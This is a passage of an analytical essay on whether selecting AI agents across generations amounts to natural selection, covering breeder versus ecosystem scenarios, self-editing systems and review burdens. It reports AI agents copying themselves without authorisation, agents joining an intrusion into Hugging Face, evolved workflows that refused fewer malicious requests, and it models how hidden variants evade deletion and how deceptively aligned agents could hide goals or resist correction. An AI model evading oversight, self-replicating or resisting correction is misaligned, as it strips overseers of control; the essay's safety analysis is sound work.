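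The results on mathematical proofs give more reason for caution. The new system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the baseline's prover and 4.07 for one designed by people. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, its prover no longer led the human-designed one, averaging 4.03 against 4.08. It also earned full marks less often, on 48.3 percent of gradings against 55.0 percent. These differences are within the margins of error, but they are what we would expect if the prover had partly adapted to what the grader that evolved alongside it scores highly.

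In programming, where ordinary tests exist, the evolved reviewer served as an additional judge. The tests still determined part of the score, so an agent couldn't succeed just by getting the reviewer's approval. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the new system's agent solved 82.1 percent of held-out tasks with GPT-6 Astra at low effort, compared with 75.0 percent for the baseline's agent. At high effort the gap was smaller, with 85.7 percent against 82.1. On Polyglot, the results were 71.7 and 69.9 percent.

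The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes its work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed. None of the main experiments measured whether agents tampered with files or complied with harmful requests. An evolving evaluator could help with such traits if the anchor included examples of them, since rival evaluators that recognised them would then score higher. A developer could also use the same replacement rule in a search with a fixed proposer, so that the evaluators change while the agents still take no part in writing their successors.

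## When does selection by developers become natural selection?

In one sense, selection by developers is already natural selection. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is one type of natural selection. A cow that gives more milk has more calves because a farmer keeps her, and a faster gazelle has more young because lions catch the slower ones. The Price equation applies to both. But people who worry that AI will evolve usually mean only selection that nobody runs.

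Selection by developers and natural selection need the same conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants have more offspring than others. None of them requires intelligence, goals or life. The three bug-repairing agents in the earlier example meet all three conditions, because their harnesses differ, offspring start from a parent's harness, and the developer gives the best agent more offspring. But the developer can end their evolution at any time by not making another generation.

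### What AI systems can do without people

Of the conditions for natural selection, variation depends least on people. Language models already write the variants in searches such as AgentBreeder, and some agents change during ordinary operation. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system whose agent rewrites its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one long run. Heredity requires almost no extra work, because a copied file is identical to the original. A copied agent also inherits what its parent learned, if the parent stored it in a file.

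People still mostly determine how much each AI model reproduces. Companies decide which models to train and deploy, customers decide which to pay for, and hobbyists decide which to download. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) notes that AI systems in experiments have copied themselves without explicit instruction, and in some cases without authorisation, but that this ability is not yet a product of evolution. A few successful copies don't make an evolving population, because a lineage needs computing power for every copy and must keep it for many generations.

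Even when people make every copy, a trait can also spread without anyone choosing it. Suppose two public templates for coding agents start with the same number of copies, and one adds a line crediting itself to every project it works on. The line leads more people to the template, so its copies increase by 20 percent a month, while the other's increase by 10 percent. After two years, it has about eight times as many copies as the other. Its author may have added the line as a courtesy, and no user wanted an agent that advertises itself. Lo and Zhao (2026) make the general point in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, even if they don't intend to reproduce.

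### Competition and the case for selfish AI

Hendrycks applies this reasoning to companies and armies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). A company that lets its AI act with less supervision can work faster than a cautious rival. The rival then has to do the same or lose customers, even if its managers would rather go slowly. Over many rounds, the AI systems that remain are those that take over human roles, gain influence and are hard to switch off. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, whether or not they have feelings, because their behaviour spreads them at the expense of people.

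In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but claim that intelligent direction makes evolution less Darwinian. They build on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that being Darwinian is a matter of degree along several dimensions. Companies and their customers want obedient products, so competition between companies may favour obedience. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI systems to domesticated animals. A wild animal may gain food by attacking, but a dog that attacks people loses its chance to breed, even when breeders compete fiercely.

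This reply works best for harms that the buyer can see and bears. A bite is obvious and happens to someone the owner knows. But if an agent saves its owner money by passing risks to strangers, the owner has a reason to choose it anyway. Boudry and Friederich have a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but they don't establish what buyers will reward.

The comparison with animals also depends on what domestication means. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses control over reproduction as the test, and by that standard house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. Biologists disagree about the definition, and Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control. Successful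 planned breeding is therefore only part of the history of farm animals and pets. For AI, it's clearer to ask who controls reproduction than whether a system is domesticated.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask this question in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. In their *breeder scenario*, people set the fitness criteria and control which AI systems reproduce. In their *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

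Tierra is a confined example of the second kind. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time inside a virtual machine. People fix the machine's rules, but they set no fitness function and choose no parents. Parasites evolved in Tierra, and then parasites of the parasites. Its programs change through random errors, so an ecosystem can exist without self-redesign, and the table shows that the reverse is also possible.

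| Who writes the variants | People control reproduction | Nobody controls reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes or a fixed model | AgentBreeder | Tierra |
| The agent itself | Darwin Gödel Machine | A self-editing agent that spreads on its own (hypothetical) |

Müller and colleagues nevertheless see the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because its agents also improve their own ability to write code. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose its benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduces in the wild. He is right about where the system belongs in the table. But selecting agents for programming skill also produces agents that would be better at copying themselves if they got the chance, so it can make an escape more dangerous even if developers don't give up any control over reproduction.

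An escaped agent might also adapt faster than an animal. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that unrelated bacteria have already evolved. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues think a language model could do something similar by working out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finding existing code that provides them. It wouldn't have to wait for the right mutation, and its copies would inherit the new code at once.

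Müller and colleagues' main objection to the domestication argument is that breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Breeders have mostly changed traits like fur colour and milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can keep an animal in a field. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people's control over animals depends on having more of it than the animals do. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't create a wish to escape, but weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only output moves. A coding agent runs commands on a computer, so selecting it for skill could also make it better at getting around restrictions.

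An AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to cause trouble. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the behaviour of mammals. *Robot Evolution* makes a similar point about physical robots, which might do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence.

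### Why partial control selects for evasion

Antibiotics kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect limit on AI reproduction to have the same effect, leaving the agents that evade it to multiply. Consider a hypothetical escaped agent. In each round, every copy makes four new copies and then stops. Security software deletes 90 percent of the ordinary copies but only 50 percent of the copies of a variant that hides better. On average, an ordinary agent leaves 0.4 surviving copies and the variant leaves 2.

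| Round | Ordinary agents | Hidden agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

For four rounds, the software appears to be working, but by round 10 the population is back to its original size. The software now deletes only half of each new generation.

Müller and colleagues conclude that people need "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They also propose treating variants of models, including adapters and merges, as genetic material. *Robot Evolution* had earlier called for central control over the reproduction of evolving robots.

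Control can work without being perfect. If the software deleted 80 percent of the hidden copies, each hidden agent would leave 0.8 survivors on average, and that lineage would die out too. Smallpox died out this way, although doctors never prevented every infection. But a shrinking population keeps producing variants. The 1,000 ordinary agents would make about 6,700 more copies before dying out, and if one new copy in 10,000 hid better, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one of them did. The demand for complete control makes most sense as advice to stop replication before it starts, while there are few copies and few chances for one that hides better to appear.

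Stricter punishment can also make evasion more common. Lo and Zhao show this in a model where people restrict AI systems that they judge to be working only for their own replication. In the simple version below, the numbers are invented and P is the number of offspring a system loses when people restrict it.

- A self-directed system has 10 offspring, and people catch it half the time, so it expects 10 − 0.5P.
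- A system that genuinely complies has 8, because helping people uses up resources. People wrongly restrict it one time in ten, so it expects 8 − 0.1P.
- A system that evades the check has 7, because evasion is costly, and it never loses any.

Compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty P is between 5 and 10. Below 5, the penalty is too weak to discourage self-directed behaviour. Above 10, a compliant system loses so much from the occasional wrong judgment that evasion is the better strategy. Better evaluation would widen the range. If people never restricted a compliant system by mistake, evasion would not be advantageous at any penalty.

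### Boudry's answer in PNAS, and the authors' reply

In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral* with the authors' reply. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thought the paper overstated how close it is. Boudry's longer version shows that much of the dispute is about who counts as a breeder.

Müller and colleagues argued that public model weights already create something more like ecology than farming. Anyone can copy and modify the models, and companies that select for docility can't stop later users from selecting for virality, attacks or the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Dogs and medieval crops also came from thousands of separate and often unconscious decisions. He adds that because breeders want different traits, one selfish type is less likely to take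 over everywhere. In his view, if a criminal breeds AI systems for attacks, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, not from blind evolution.

This works for the criminal, who wants the trait and chooses it, but not for the self-advertising template, whose users never wanted what they were spreading. Differences in users' tastes wouldn't help either, because a trait that makes agents easier to find can spread whatever users want.

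The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry says that language models produce deceptive text because they continue stories, and that developers select against it by retraining models that do it. Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of the deception doesn't matter, because an agent that can mislead people has leverage over them and might use it to replicate.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that deception in biology serves something whose own survival is at stake. He argues that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, and he quotes Drexler's view that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face survival pressures. This describes a chatbot at work fairly well, but it doesn't fit searches such as DarwinX or AgentBreeder, where a whole harness's score affects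 how many offspring it gets. If a misleading report can raise the score, as in Harris's model of deception, then a breeder scenario contains the feedback loop that Boudry finds missing.

The authors' reply stresses that breeding can go wrong even while people keep full control, because developers can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare disasters. Boudry accepts the premise but notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. A missed fault can do more harm, however, when an agent has many copies. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a disaster, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, because an agent that bad would pass all the tests 5 percent of the time. A dog breeder who misses a fault of this size has a few bad dogs, while a company that runs the agent a million times a day could have 3,000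 failures a day.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle fails to account for what people lose by going without a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. He makes an exception for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

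The remaining dispute is about timing and how bad an escape would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A reader of his earlier post notes that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it. How long it kept them would depend on whether they helped it spread, and feral animals can change quickly.

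### When AI systems still need people

The parasite comparison assumes that the parasite needs its host. Lo and Zhao model what happens as that need declines. In their model, people no longer choose every parent, but they still influence reproduction by restoring AI systems after failures. Each lineage has a heritable probability f that a copy will spend resources helping people instead of replicating itself. Since the copies share weights and infrastructure, one failure can hit them all at once, and selection favours the value of f with the highest long-run growth.

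Suppose that in normal periods, helpful copies multiply by 1.5 and self-directed ones by 2. In one period out of five, a shared failure destroys every copy that people don't restore, and people restore only the helpful ones. The long-run growth factor is

(2 − 0.5f)^0.8 × f^0.2

The lineage grows fastest at f = 0.8, by about 39 percent per period. A lineage that never helps disappears in the first failure, and one that always helps grows by about 38 percent. Helping people works like insurance against failures, so selection favours a good deal of it even though no AI in the model cares about people.

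The result depends on people restoring the right copies. If they also restore some self-directed copies by mistake, the best value of f falls, and it reaches zero once more than half of those copies survive a failure. This happens whether people or the AI systems themselves restore the copies. More reliable recovery software could therefore remove the AI systems' reason to help people, even though nobody selected against helpfulness.

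Lo and Zhao describe other ways to lose it. As the AI population grows, there is less human help available for each system. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but everybody shares the benefits, so people are tempted to leave the checking to others. Even if selection still favours AIs that give people some help, it may be less than people need to survive.

Lo and Zhao's model supports Boudry's parasite argument only if AI lineages can't recover without people. In that case, a decline in the human population also weakens the AI systems, so they can't drive the human population to zero. If AI lineages can recover and grow alone, this protection disappears. These results are derived from assumptions about growth and restoration, so they can be used to identify what to watch for but not to predict a date.

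### Replication without a designer, and individuals made of two species

In an ordinary evolutionary search, the programmer writes the code that copies the winners. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where nobody does this and self-replication emerges among the programs. If random programs can overwrite each other, most produce only noise, but one that happens to write its own instructions over a neighbour leaves two copies of itself. The programs that copy themselves best then become common, without anyone having defined fitness.

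So an ecosystem can begin without anyone deciding to build a replicator. We can't infer from this how likely a modern AI agent is to escape, because the soup's replicators are short enough to arise by chance and the experimenters provide all the computing power. A language model with billions of weights can't arise by chance, so a modern agent would have to start from a model that people trained and then find machines to run it.

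Paul Rainey considers a different outcome, in which people and AI become one evolutionary unit instead of competitors. Biologists call it a *transition in individuality* when separate individuals become parts of a larger one, as when single cells gave rise to animals. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey distinguishes these from transitions that only change how information is stored and passed on. A transition in individuality must also create a new unit on which selection acts. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that growing interdependence between humans and AI could lead to such a transition.

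Pairs of a person and an AI are far from meeting Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which require that the pairs vary, produce new pairs and pass on their differences. Today a child doesn't inherit a parent's AI assistant, and the number of copies of an assistant doesn't depend on how many children its users have. That would change if parents handed trained assistants down to their children and families with certain assistants had more grandchildren. Even then, selection on the pairs could move only as fast as human generations, while selection among the AI systems alone could run through thousands of generations in the same time.

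### What would mark the crossing

Rana and Singh think the distinction between breeder and ecosystem needs measurable thresholds. They propose to check an AI system, together with the software and services around it, for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, merging or further training.
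- Rewards, markets, user engagement or the need to avoid removal favour some variants over others.
- It has access to an environment in which it can act, such as a browser or rented computers.

Most of these are already common, and a breeder's search can have all of them inside a sandbox. Unauthorized access isn't enough to mark the crossing to natural selection either. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had escaped the developer's control, but an ecosystem also requires lineages that keep reproducing.

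The clearest sign would be the average number of lasting new copies that each copy produces without any human decision, a measure borrowed from epidemiology. If the number is 0.3, then 100 escaped agents produce 30 more, then 9, then about 3, and the lineage ends after about 43 new copies. If it stays above 1, the population grows even if every developer stops making copies. Identical copies can spread without evolving, so investigators would also have to find that the copies differ, that the differences persist, and that the types that survive removal make up a growing share of the population. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merges, which would make such a change much easier to detect.

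A gradual shift to natural selection through the market would be harder to notice, because people would still be making the copies. The sign would be a trait that keeps spreading after the people involved have recognised it and want to get rid of it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it and release a corrected version. But a company can't recall weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded, and if the unwanted trait makes those copies popular, the corrected version will have to compete with them.

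## Does selection avoid the dangers attributed to recursive self-improvement?

Selection protects best against runaway speed, provided the products of a search don't help build the next proposer. It only partly protects against the other dangers. An agent that doesn't write its successor can't use the rewrite to defend its goals, but any goal that nobody scores can still drift. Hidden aims can arise with either method. People can inspect each generation, but they can do the same with self-editing agents that work in generations. These protections also depend on developers keeping the proposer fixed, and several recent systems show why they might not.

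### How selected code can speed up its own proposer

With a fixed proposer, the feedback that Good described can't start within a search. But it can start if the developer uses the search's results to build a better proposer, as with AlphaEvolve.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which one component assembles a prompt from earlier programs. Two Gemini models then write new programs, a fast one to cover many ideas and a stronger one to add depth. Automated evaluators run and score the results, and a database determines which programs appear in later prompts. The system is close to step 2 of the scale, although it can also evolve some of the instructions in its prompts.

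One search compared ways of dividing up a large matrix multiplication, an operation that Gemini's training repeats constantly. The winner made this operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Selection had therefore produced code that helps train the models that write such code, without any agent rewriting itself.

The overall saving was small because the routine accounted for little of the training time. If the routine now runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes 19 percent less time. Since this shortened training by 1 percent, the routine must have taken up about 5 percent of training time. Eliminating it entirely would therefore have saved only about 5 percent.

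For gains to run away, each must lead to another at least as large. Suppose the first gain is g and every gain makes possible a further one r times its size. The total is

g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r), if r is below 1

With g = 1 percent and r = 0.5, the gains add up to 2 percent. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Google DeepMind has published several values of g but no estimate of r. Saving computing time in training doesn't by itself make the next Gemini a better proposer, so r also depends on how Google uses what it saves.

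But there are many such routes, and their effects could add up. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system is now a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, and engineers have built one of its circuit designs into the silicon. It also took only two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. Saving engineers' time may matter more than the 1 percent, because it lets the company try more ideas in a year.

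Testing slows this feedback down. Scoring a harness takes a few runs, but *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that measuring one proposed change to the development of a language model takes a full training run. The paper's method would reduce the delay by training a model to propose improvements using predicted gains, with a small number of real runs to correct the predictions.

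A search can also run out of improvements. In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026), an agent's score on a question-answering benchmark rose for a few rounds and then levelled off, while the loop continued to round 40. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them describe improving a system against a fixed outside evaluator, a process they say converges. They add that the most advanced work happens inside companies and that outsiders can see it only when the companies publish it.

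These constraints also slow self-redesign. Selection additionally lets the developer stop the results of one search from being used to build the next proposer, though Google had an obvious commercial reason not to do so.

### Goals that agents guard, and goals that drift

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent able to modify itself has a reason to keep its goals unchanged, because it judges every possible future by its current goals, including futures in which its goals are different. An agent that aims to repair as many bugs as possible, for example, would reject an edit that made it aim to save money instead, since it would expect to repair fewer bugs afterward. Omohundro allowed some exceptions, such as agents with goals about their own goals. The danger is that the same reasoning would lead an agent to resist people who want to correct a mistaken goal.

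Under selection, agents don't write their successors, which removes their most direct way of resisting correction. The developer can give the next variant a different goal without any agent's cooperation. If one lineage resists correction, the developer can also breed from another, but this advantage comes from having a population, so an archive of self-editing agents provides it too.

But by Omohundro's reasoning, an agent that can't protect its goals by editing itself would still have a reason to protect them. If it understood how the developer chooses parents, it could protect those goals by hiding them and scoring well, or by getting itself copied outside the developer's control.

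Goal preservation would also be useful if the first agent's goals were good, since an agent that guarded them would carry them through any number of rewrites. Selection doesn't protect a trait that nobody scores. Suppose a harness tells the agent to ask before it deletes files, no test depends on this line, and the proposer drops it in 1 percent of rewrites. If one variant survives in each generation, the chance that the line has gone after 80 generations is

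1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55 percent

A larger population doesn't help in the long run. The geneticist Motoo Kimura showed in 1968 that traits with no effect on fitness replace each other at the same rate in populations of any size. With 16 variants instead of one, 16 times as many variants lose the line, but each has only a 1 in 16 chance of becoming the ancestor of all later agents.

The developer can score the line or make it read-only, but this works only for traits that someone has thought of. Scoring also carries a risk, because under the conditions of Harris's convergence theorem, selection maximizes the scored traits, including any deception that the score rewards.

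Omohundro's argument concerns agents that plan far ahead with consistent goals, and current agents don't fit that description well. The models that trained themselves in the experiments of Shao and colleagues became steadily less safe, so they evidently didn't guard the behaviour they had learned in safety training. For today's systems, drift is the more immediate problem with both methods, and freezing the model limits drift to what the prompts and code contribute.

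### Aims that nobody selected for

A search can also produce agents with aims of their own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues make this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

1. A developer's search looks for systems that score well on some objective.
2. On varied tasks, a system may score well by doing a search of its own. It considers possible actions and picks those that rate highest by an objective it contains. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a *mesa-optimizer*.
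3. The outer search responds only to scores, so it can keep any inner objective that gives good results on the tasks it uses.
4. On other tasks, the system may pursue the inner objective just as skilfully, with results that the developer never wanted.

For example, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people make that their aim. They want things like food, sex and company, which used to lead to descendants, and many now use contraception.

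The workflow that AFlow evolved in Shao and colleagues' experiment contains something similar on a small scale. Its last step was biased towards detailed answers, which suited the programming tests but also favoured malicious code. Shao and colleagues could trace the fault because the workflow has separate steps with readable outputs, whereas an objective inside a model's weights would be much harder to find.

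Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well only in order to get through selection. They give three conditions for it: the agent must care about what happens after the current round, understand that the developer is selecting it and for what, and expect the selection to end. Breeding can easily meet the last condition, because selection usually ends for a winner when the developer deploys it. The first is harder to meet with a frozen model that starts each task afresh, unless the harness passes notes from one generation to the next.

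### Pope's objection to the evolution example

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution is a bad guide to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow in many fields at once and the methods for keeping it aligned fail. People who expect it often point out that human abilities grew far faster than evolution could have improved them.

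Pope attributes that growth to an unusual arrangement in which evolution searches over brains and each brain then learns for itself. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, everything a brain has learned is lost at death, but human culture began to preserve some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

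In Pope's view, AI developers have no such reserve to release, because they use most of their computing to train one large model instead of millions of small learners that they then delete. To repeat the human case, a developer would have to create a learner inside the search whose objective omits human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the search itself, and let it run unsupervised.

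Pope makes a similar reply to the usual argument about goals, which treats modern people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then deployed in another. He counts them as a fresh training run instead, because they learn their values in today's world, starting at birth. He therefore sees no evidence in them about how a trained model will behave in new situations.

Selection across generations is an outer search over agents that developers later discard, which is closer to the arrangement that Pope says AI training lacks. How far this weakens his reply about a sudden jump in ability depends on how much the agents learn between rounds of selection. In a harness search with a frozen model, they learn little. An agent that attempts 100 tasks in 20 turns each takes 2,000 turns before the next selection, compared with 1.2 billion updates in a human generation, and its weights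 never change. The developer also supervises the process. Pope's reply therefore still holds for such searches.

A small version of the mechanism has appeared, though. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes self-editing agents that developed a persistent memory during a search. One agent noted that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer of papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a successor should combine the two. Later generations read such notes and so inherited part of what earlier agents had learned, as people do through culture. No jump like the human one followed, as Pope would expect when there is little wasted learning to recover.

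Pope's reply about goals weakens more if agents keep a memory. Suppose a developer breeds such agents, selects the rules for what they remember, and gives each customer a copy of the winner. Each copy starts fresh and builds up its own memory. The copies are then learning in a different environment from the one in which their way of learning was selected, as modern people do in Pope's account. A rule like "repeat what earned high ratings" could do well in tests and still lead a deployed copy to grant unreasonable refunds, as the agent in Shao and colleagues' customer service simulation learned to do. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks avoids this problem.

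Pope also expects most alignment techniques to survive advances in capability. He lists eight techniques and eleven advances, predicts that none of the advances will catastrophically interfere with any of the techniques, and urges researchers to measure the interference. The advances he lists are all changes to how developers build or train models. Changes to the harness may do more harm, since AFlow's evolved workflow refused far fewer malicious requests while the model stayed the same.

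He still considers a fast takeoff possible if AI systems contribute to AI research, as AlphaEvolve has begun to do. He thinks it would be less abrupt than the human case and would leave time for experiments along the way.

### Who reviews 1,280 configurations?

Each generation gives people a chance to inspect the agents and stop the search. But a search with 16 variants in each of 80 generations produces 1,280 configurations. The table shows the work involved if a careful review of one configuration takes half an hour, which is a guess.

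| What people review | Configurations | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every variant | 1,280 | 640 |
| The one survivor of each generation | 80 | 40 |
| Every tenth survivor | 8 | 4 |

Reviewing all 1,280 variants would take one person 16 working weeks. If the search runs for a week, the developer needs 16 full-time reviewers or has to slow the search down. Reviewing only the survivors is manageable, and it covers every configuration that has offspring. However, the other variants also run during the tests, and a dangerous one can do harm before anyone reads its code. The OpenAI agents that took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face were still under evaluation. The sandbox therefore has to contain every variant, including those that nobody will review.

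A reviewer who compares each surviving agent only with its parent may approve 80 small edits that each look harmless but together remove an important safeguard, so some reviews should compare the latest agent with the first.

A developer could have a fixed language model screen every variant. Suppose 13 of the 1,280 variants are dangerous and the screener has a 95 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 percent. The real risk could be higher, because the misses may share a cause, and selection can favour variants that pass a check without having the property it tests for.

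Tracking measurements that the search doesn't optimise also helps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends this after using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The search closed about half the gap between a simple probe and the best possible one. The researchers used only two of its designs in later comparisons, one from early in the search and one from the end.

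Self-editing systems can pause between generations, as selection can, and both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents work in discrete rounds. But selection is easier to review when the proposer is fixed, because reviewers need to study the proposer only once. In Hyperagents, any version may also change how later versions are produced, and the effect may not appear until several generations later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could evolve far faster than people can audit them.

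### Why developers make the improver editable

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed step uses a failed run to generate an instruction for what the agent should improve. Hyperagents removes this step. Each agent is a single program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other modifies programs and can rewrite both parts, including itself. The modifying part starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The language model, the evaluator, the tasks, the budget and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed, partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

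Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared several versions on two tasks outside programming. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In the other, it writes a reward function used to train a simulated robot. The table gives the median score on held-out tests over five runs. On the paper task, a score of 1 means every prediction was right.

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
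|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent makes every change | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for programming | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The fixed improver, which is selection alone, did badly, but it was again a very basic proposer. The zeros for paper review are also partly due to a trivial fault. The starting agent doesn't answer in the required format, and a typical run with the fixed improver never corrected this.

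The version that people adapted by hand is more informative. Its agents still edit themselves, but their instructions on what to improve come from a fixed, human-written step. Its scores were not significantly below those of Hyperagents. On programming, for which people had designed the original step, Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It rose from 14 to 34 percent on the 50 Polyglot exercises, compared with 38 percent for the older system. An editable improver therefore mainly saved people the work of adapting the system to each new kind of task, which gives a developer with many kinds of tasks a strong reason to want one.

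*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, arguing that a search strategy that works early often narrows later search to similar solutions, and that a system that can adjust only some of its parts can't fix problems in the others. The system it describes, built at Huawei, is a single agent that searches for better programs. The agent decides how many candidates to try, examines the results, and may then rewrite its diagnostic tools and its rules for choosing parents, making changes and keeping survivors. Only the task, the official evaluator and the budget of 100 candidates are fixed. In some runs, the agent sent part of the work to a different language model.

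In one run, the agent found that its large improvements came only from programs smaller than about 27 kilobytes, which its own survival rule had been discarding because they scored lower. It changed the rule to protect the best small program. A fixed rule would have kept discarding small programs until a person noticed.

Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three search systems that used the same model and the same number of candidates. Organon got the best result on 17 of 21 tasks, tied on one and lost on three. They also report that on 14 tasks at least 70 percent of the improvement came after the agent first revised itself. This is weak evidence that the revisions helped, because the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 candidates, so most of the improvement would have come after it even if revisions had no effect. Ahmed and colleagues did not run the system with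 revisions switched off, and they leave such tests to future work.

The agent also made a median of 11 revisions per run, and some were wrong. In one run, a reversed survival rule kept the five weakest candidates. Scores alone could not have revealed the error, according to Ahmed and colleagues, but the agent found it in the history of its components. It then restored a discarded program, from which the eventual winner descended. The agent checks whether a revision works as intended and whether later results support keeping it. A rule that raised scores while discarding safer agents could pass both checks.

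Each of these systems lets agents change something that an earlier one kept fixed.

| System | Instructions for what to improve | Choice of parents and survivors | Official evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Editable | Fixed, except in a side experiment | Fixed |
| Organon | Editable | Editable | Fixed |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Editable | Fixed | Replaceable by a fixed rule |

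In all four cases, researchers chose to move the boundary, and no agent broke through it. Companies are making similar choices. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a workspace for model development that an internal version of MiniMax's M2.7 model wrote entirely. The model now helps run experiments on its successors, while people review the major decisions. It found settings that raised scores on the company's own tests by 30 percent.

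File permissions can stop an agent from editing its improver, but they can't stop a developer who wants better results from changing the permissions. Keeping to selection therefore requires a fixed proposer good enough that developers have little reason to change them. Hyperagents offers one way to get such a proposer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze them, and had them write agents for a new task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, their best agents scored 0.63, compared with 0.00 for agents written by the original improver. When both kinds of improver could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the scores were almost the same, 0.64 and 0.61, so the evolved improvers mainly had a head start.

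With a frozen improver like this, reviewers would have one proposer to study before each search, and the search itself would stay on step 2. But replacing the improver with a better one after every search would make the whole programme recursive.

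## Do current safety thresholds and laws cover development by selection?

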